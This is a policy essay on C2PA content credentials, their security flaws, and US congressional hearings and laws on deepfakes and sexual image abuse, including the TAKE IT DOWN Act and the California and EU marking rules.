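In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found that C2PA failed to meet its own security goals and advised against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. Both are among the uses Ibrahim most wanted for it, and the Ukraine project is an example of its use for legal evidence.

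In one failure, Adam Horshack demonstrated how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have led checking tools to reject its signatures. Months later, Adobe's tool still reported the signature on such an image as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA had made checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns.

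Golaszewski and colleagues could also replace the timestamps on signed files without detection. They could change the GPS location on pictures from a Pixel 10 Pro because the phone stores it in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect. C2PA allows this exemption so that people can remove private details. Ibrahim had told Burlison that authentication would bind the time, date and location to the file, but on this phone it didn't reliably bind the location. Some credentials had also expired. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

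The underlying cryptography was sound. The flaws were in how C2PA used it, so better rules could fix many of them. For example, Golaszewski and colleagues propose additional signatures that would let people remove a location without letting others insert a false one. The Pixel 10 Pro and a January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

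Better rules wouldn't prevent every deception, because an accurate credential can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe someone taking a real photograph and using an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the image. If a platform reduces that record to an "AI" label, a government could cite the label to dismiss the photograph as fake. They propose showing viewers which part changed and, when possible, a small copy of the original.

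### Privacy and what viewers make of labels

C2PA's rules partly meet Gregory's privacy conditions. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, the rules call for products to let creators opt in, and they allow people to remove some sensitive data, including location. But people can't remove every kind of data, and a company can build a product that overrides the privacy guidance. C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of possible harms that removed information may sometimes remain accessible and that governments could misuse the system. The World Privacy Forum also found that software can count missing C2PA data against a file when assessing its trustworthiness, which is close to the presumption Gregory warned about.

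Experiments suggest that human viewers make similar inferences. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI-generated images, participants judged false claims more accurately when the accompanying AI image had a label. But they became more likely to believe misleading posts with unlabelled images, whether the images were human-made or AI-generated. The labels didn't lead them to think harder about whether the claims were true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on British adults, found that an AI label on a text made readers think it less accurate but otherwise had limited effects.

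These studies tested labels on AI content, so they don't directly show how people would react to credentials on authentic photographs. If people reason the same way in reverse, marking some real photographs would make the unmarked ones look less trustworthy. Ibrahim proposed public education to address such misunderstandings. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research that gives some reason to doubt this would work. When only some items had a warning, people found the others more credible, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy to them.

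## What Congress was asked to do and what it did

Ibrahim ended his oral testimony with three suggestions for government. It could hold more events like the hearing to raise public awareness, legislate for transparency in digital content, and put Content Credentials on its own communications to make it harder for impostors to deceive people. He proposed no new bill, but said that legislation "can be powerful" and named three American measures: the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy each year, the Deepfake Task Force Act, and section 4.5 of President Biden's executive order on AI.

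He was more cautious in his written House statement, *Testimony of Mounir Ibrahim* (2023), where he doubted that "we can just legislate our way out of this problem." He thought government could help most with education and adoption. He wrote that many platforms "may not have the right aligned incentives" to adopt Content Credentials, and that government could align them. He didn't say whether he meant subsidies, purchasing rules or penalties, although platforms that strip credentials from uploads were one of the main obstacles to his proposal.

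### The three measures he named

Only the defense act, still a bill when Ibrahim testified, became law. Biden signed it in December 2023. Section 1524 covers a course on provenance for military media staff and a pilot program. A separate bill on the same plan, the *Digital Defense Content Provenance Act of 2023*, would place the course at the Defense Information School, for specialists in public affairs, audiovisual work and records. Under that bill, the pilot would assess whether the Defense Department should use open industry standards for its official photographs and videos. This is close to Ibrahim's third suggestion, but a feasibility pilot doesn't oblige the department to continue. A 2024 bill would have required Pentagon officials to brief members of Congress on both the course and the pilot.

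Senators introduced the Deepfake Task Force Act in 2021 to create a federal task force on deepfakes and provenance standards. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023, ten months before Ibrahim cited it.

Section 4.5 of the executive order was the most ambitious of the three, and it worked in stages. The Commerce Department first had to report on methods for authenticating content, labelling synthetic media and detecting it. Within 180 days of that report, it had to develop guidance on those methods. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish. NIST, Commerce's standards institute, published the report in 2024. But President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the instructions to agencies weren't due until about June. The revocation left the report in place but removed the legal basis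 for those instructions, which would have put Ibrahim's third suggestion into practice.

### Credentials on the government's own communications

In the month of the revocation, the National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts published guidance on provenance. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) suggests that agencies could use credentials on crime scene photographs, archives, court records and satellite images. It recommends that organizations prepare by keeping metadata intact as files move between their systems and suppliers, but says this may be "a significant challenge" for some. Agencies also have to decide whether to add credentials to files they already hold, and some can't buy cameras that sign pictures.

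Ibrahim's case had lacked an endorsement from people who don't sell the technology, and the guidance provides one. It is weak evidence of adoption, though, because it describes what agencies could do without requiring any of them to do it. The NSA and its partners also share Gregory's worry that people may come to distrust files without credentials.

In his written House statement, Ibrahim also proposed that agencies use authenticated pictures to check on aid projects in places their staff can't safely visit. His example was the Ukraine project, where a partner of the US Agency for International Development took the pictures. That agency, which had the clearest need for the method of any part of government, ceased operations in July 2025.

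The government has also used an ordinary prohibition against people who impersonate officials. In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put into effect a rule against impersonating a business or government body, according to *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026). The rule lets the FTC pursue an impostor after the fact, but it doesn't help someone who is on the phone with one.

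### Sexual deepfakes and the gap in the law

Members were more interested in AI-generated pornographic images of real people. Weeks before the hearing, boys at a New Jersey high school had circulated such images of their female classmates, and both Mace and Connolly raised the case in their opening remarks. Mace asked the panel how to protect women and children. She also cited a federal law, 15 U.S.C. 6851, which lets people sue someone who discloses intimate images of them without their consent. She said it covered real images but not deepfakes.

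Timmons described the same gap, saying in the House Oversight Committee's transcript that the law allows victims to claim $150,000 but that Congress hadn't considered deepfakes when it wrote the law. He thought that if nobody can distinguish a fake from a real image, there is no difference between them. He asked Overton whether a victim could sue under the existing law anyway. Overton said there was an argument for it, but the question was whether it would "hold water."

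Connolly asked what redress the New Jersey girls had. Overton replied that almost all states had laws against revenge porn (intimate images shared without consent), but that these didn't clearly cover deepfakes, and many states had no deepfake law. On child pornography, Burchett believed that courts wouldn't convict someone over a wholly invented face. Doermann said he wasn't a lawyer but understood that earlier laws had required a real victim and that this loophole was closing.

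Ibrahim proposed that AI models, including open-source ones, mark their output so that police can trace it and have it taken down. For this to work, the mark has to survive until police get the image and lead them to the company that ran the generator. The company has to have kept records showing which customer made the image, and what the customer did has to be illegal.

The open-source models that Ibrahim said produced many of these images break this chain early. Doermann told the members that anyone could download such tools and run them on an ordinary laptop, in which case no company has a record of the user. Gregory wrote in his statement that people can also remove some invisible watermarks from open-source generators by deleting the line of code that adds them. He cited an estimate that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. He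 also mentioned a more promising method from Meta, Stable Signature, which builds the watermark into the model so that it can't be removed by deleting a single line. That watermark would still identify only the model and not the person using it.

Tracing also achieves little if the last condition fails. In his written testimony, Overton described a case from Putnam County, New York, in which high school students made deepfake videos of a middle school principal making racist threats, including one about bringing a machine gun to school. The school district identified and disciplined the students, but the sheriff's office found that they had committed no crime. The abuse was racial rather than sexual, but the New Jersey victims faced a similar problem, because people knew that classmates were responsible but it was unclear which law they had broken.

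A deeper objection is Gregory's point that whether an image is real or fake is "often beside the point" for these victims. A girl whose classmates are passing around a fake nude image of her is humiliated even if every copy has an "AI-generated" label. She can recognize herself and report the image without a watermark, but she needs a platform that has to act on her report.

When Burchett asked about prevention, Ibrahim made the more modest claim that as more models adopt safeguards, bad actors increasingly have to use ones that are harder to operate. This seems right, since a teenager using a popular app may give up where a determined abuser wouldn't. But the benefit comes mostly from the app blocking the image from being made, which marking the output doesn't do.

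### Overton's case for penalties

Overton gave the fullest account of who is harmed by deepfakes. His written testimony cited figures from a company called Home Security Heroes, which found that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 percent of those featured women. The number of such videos had risen from 3,725 in 2022 to 21,019 in 2023. Connolly's figure of 96 percent came from an older count by another company, Sensity, according to FedScoop's *AI deepfake detection requires NSF and DARPA funding and new legislation*. Companies can count only the videos they find, so these percentages are probably less reliable than they look, but both counts found that most deepfake videos were pornographic.

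Overton argued that this abuse damages democracy as well as its victims by driving women out of public life. His written testimony describes Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who criticized Prime Minister Modi on the BBC. Someone then put her face in a sex video, and people shared it more than 40,000 times. She stopped writing for a time and suffered heart palpitations and anxiety. For women of color, sexual and racial abuse can combine. Overton cited a study showing that women of color running for Congress in 2020 received violent abuse online four times as often as white candidates.

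Some of Overton's evidence also concerns the technical remedies. In one study of three deepfake detectors, error rates differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups, and the faces of Asian or African women were up to three times as likely as those of white men to be wrongly labelled fake. Provenance could create a similar bias. Overton cites Riana Pfefferkorn's argument that if only expensive phones can authenticate video, people may disbelieve recordings of police violence from the cheaper phones that many people of color use. Ibrahim's plan to build signing into phone chips would reduce this problem only once cheap phones had those chips.

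Overton called one pending bill, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, "a good start." Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, had introduced it that May, and Connolly was a cosponsor. It would have banned the sharing of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and let victims sue. FedScoop reports that it would also have protected plaintiffs' anonymity and made clear that consent to the creation of an image wasn't consent to its distribution. Overton wanted criminal and civil penalties, for distributors as well as creators, without a requirement to prove intent that would make cases too hard to win. The bill didn't pass before that Congress ended.

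Connolly supported the bill but thought the issue was "not as simple as it seems." He imagined a caricaturist using AI to depict a politician as the emperor with no clothes. The picture would be political satire, but also a nude image of a real person made without consent. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision, public officials can win a libel case only by proving that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Overton agreed that the law had to protect satire and parody, but said that the sexual targeting of women in politics was a problem even when the people doing it called it satire. He referred Connolly to a 2019 article in which the law professor Mary Anne Franks argued that such images contribute little to the debate that free speech is supposed to protect.

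Later, Overton told Timmons that courts accept disclosure requirements much more readily than outright restrictions. This is a better legal argument for marking than any Ibrahim offered. But disclosure, the remedy most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, also does the least for victims of sexual deepfakes.

### What Gregory and Doermann wanted from Congress

In his written statement, Gregory asked for a targeted federal law on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, written in consultation with the people they harm. He treated provenance and detection research as answers to other problems. He told Mace that search engines made the images easy to find and that victims couldn't be expected to chase every copy themselves. He wanted everyone involved to have duties, from the companies that build models to the platforms that distribute the results, and a general data privacy law to limit what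 provenance systems could collect.

Doermann recommended media literacy in schools, stronger laws on the use of a person's likeness or voice without permission, and more research funding. He was also blunter than Ibrahim about platforms' incentives, telling Burlison that they earn advertising money from clicks and that if the law can't hold them responsible, "it makes it very difficult to convince them to do anything."

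### More hearings, and a change in what Ibrahim asked for

Congress readily took Ibrahim's first suggestion. On March 12, 2024, Mace's subcommittee held another hearing, "Addressing Real Harm Caused by Deepfakes," which shifted the focus from authenticating images to the people they harm. Carl Szabo testified for NetChoice, a trade association of online companies (*Testimony of Carl Szabo*, 2024). The U.S. House of Representatives record also lists Ari Ezra Waldman, the Democrats' witness, who had written the 2019 article with Franks, and a witness from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, submitted a statement from Franks and a news article arguing that a recent wave of Taylor Swift deepfakes had been preventable.

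Ibrahim returned to Congress on November 19, 2024, to testify before a Senate subcommittee on consumer protection. Dorota Mani, whom the Senate record describes as the mother of a victim of deepfake pornography, also testified. In his written testimony, Ibrahim gave more space to such victims than he had a year earlier. He cited a survey across ten countries in which 2.2 percent of respondents said they had been victims and 1.8 percent admitted creating or sharing such pornography. But his main remedy was still provenance, and most of his examples concerned fraud, insurance and labels on social media.

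His requests had become narrower. He asked for money for education and for research on how provenance could best help consumers, more hearings, and attention to work already under way at NIST and in the Senate's bipartisan AI roadmap. His November 2023 statement to the Senate forum had called on the government to be a "first-mover" by putting Content Credentials on its own communications, but he no longer asked for this. Perhaps a hearing on consumer fraud was the wrong place for that request. He may also have felt less need to ask, since he could now cite LinkedIn, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook as sites using the credentials.

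Congress continued to hold hearings. In 2025 Consumer Reports told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that it had tested six voice-cloning services and found that many lacked basic safeguards, such as making customers read out a statement of consent. In July 2026 Ferraro, a lawyer who had advised the Secretary of Homeland Security, told the Senate's committee on aging about deepfake scams against older people. His first recommendation, like Ibrahim's almost three years earlier, was education and awareness. He also noted that there was still no national law on the subject.

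### A law against the harm

Congress did act on sexual deepfakes by passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made, with prison terms of up to two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. They had until May 2026 to set up a process for this.

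The act requires no provenance record or watermark. A victim asking for removal has to identify the image and state that it was published without her consent, but she doesn't have to prove that it is fake. This fits Gregory's point about real and fake. The act also gives platforms the legal responsibility Doermann thought they needed, and it partly answers Connolly's question about the naked emperor. Its criminal provision covers an AI-made image only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from an authentic one, which excludes an obvious caricature. For images of adults, it also exempts matters of public concern.

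Gregory and Overton had both asked for a federal law on these images, but so had many other people. Neither of Ibrahim's testimonies had proposed a law like this one. The act also doesn't close the gap that Mace and Timmons had found, because it didn't amend 15 U.S.C. 6851 or create a separate right for victims to sue. In January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would create that right.

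The FTC enforces the 48-hour removal rule. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned Congress in May 2025 that the agency would need more staff and better systems for handling complaints. Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul* reports that the chair of the House subcommittee responsible for the FTC's budget agreed that its flat $425.7 million wouldn't cover the cost.

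### Laws that require marking

The legal duties closest to Ibrahim's proposal came from California and the European Union. California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. An October 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026. Ibrahim had been vague about pressure on platforms, but the amendment also gave large platforms specific duties from January 2027, including showing users the provenance data attached to a file and not knowingly stripping it out.

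In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The NSA and its partners, who also called for transparency laws, gave August 2026 as the date for labelling under the act. A later amendment gave generators already on the market a few more months.

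Neither law solves the problem of modified models running on personal computers. California tries to control these models through their licenses. A company that licenses its generator to others must require them to keep the hidden disclosure working, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled it. Revoking a license can stop a business that wants to obey the law, but it doesn't remove the model from the computer of someone making sexual images of a classmate.
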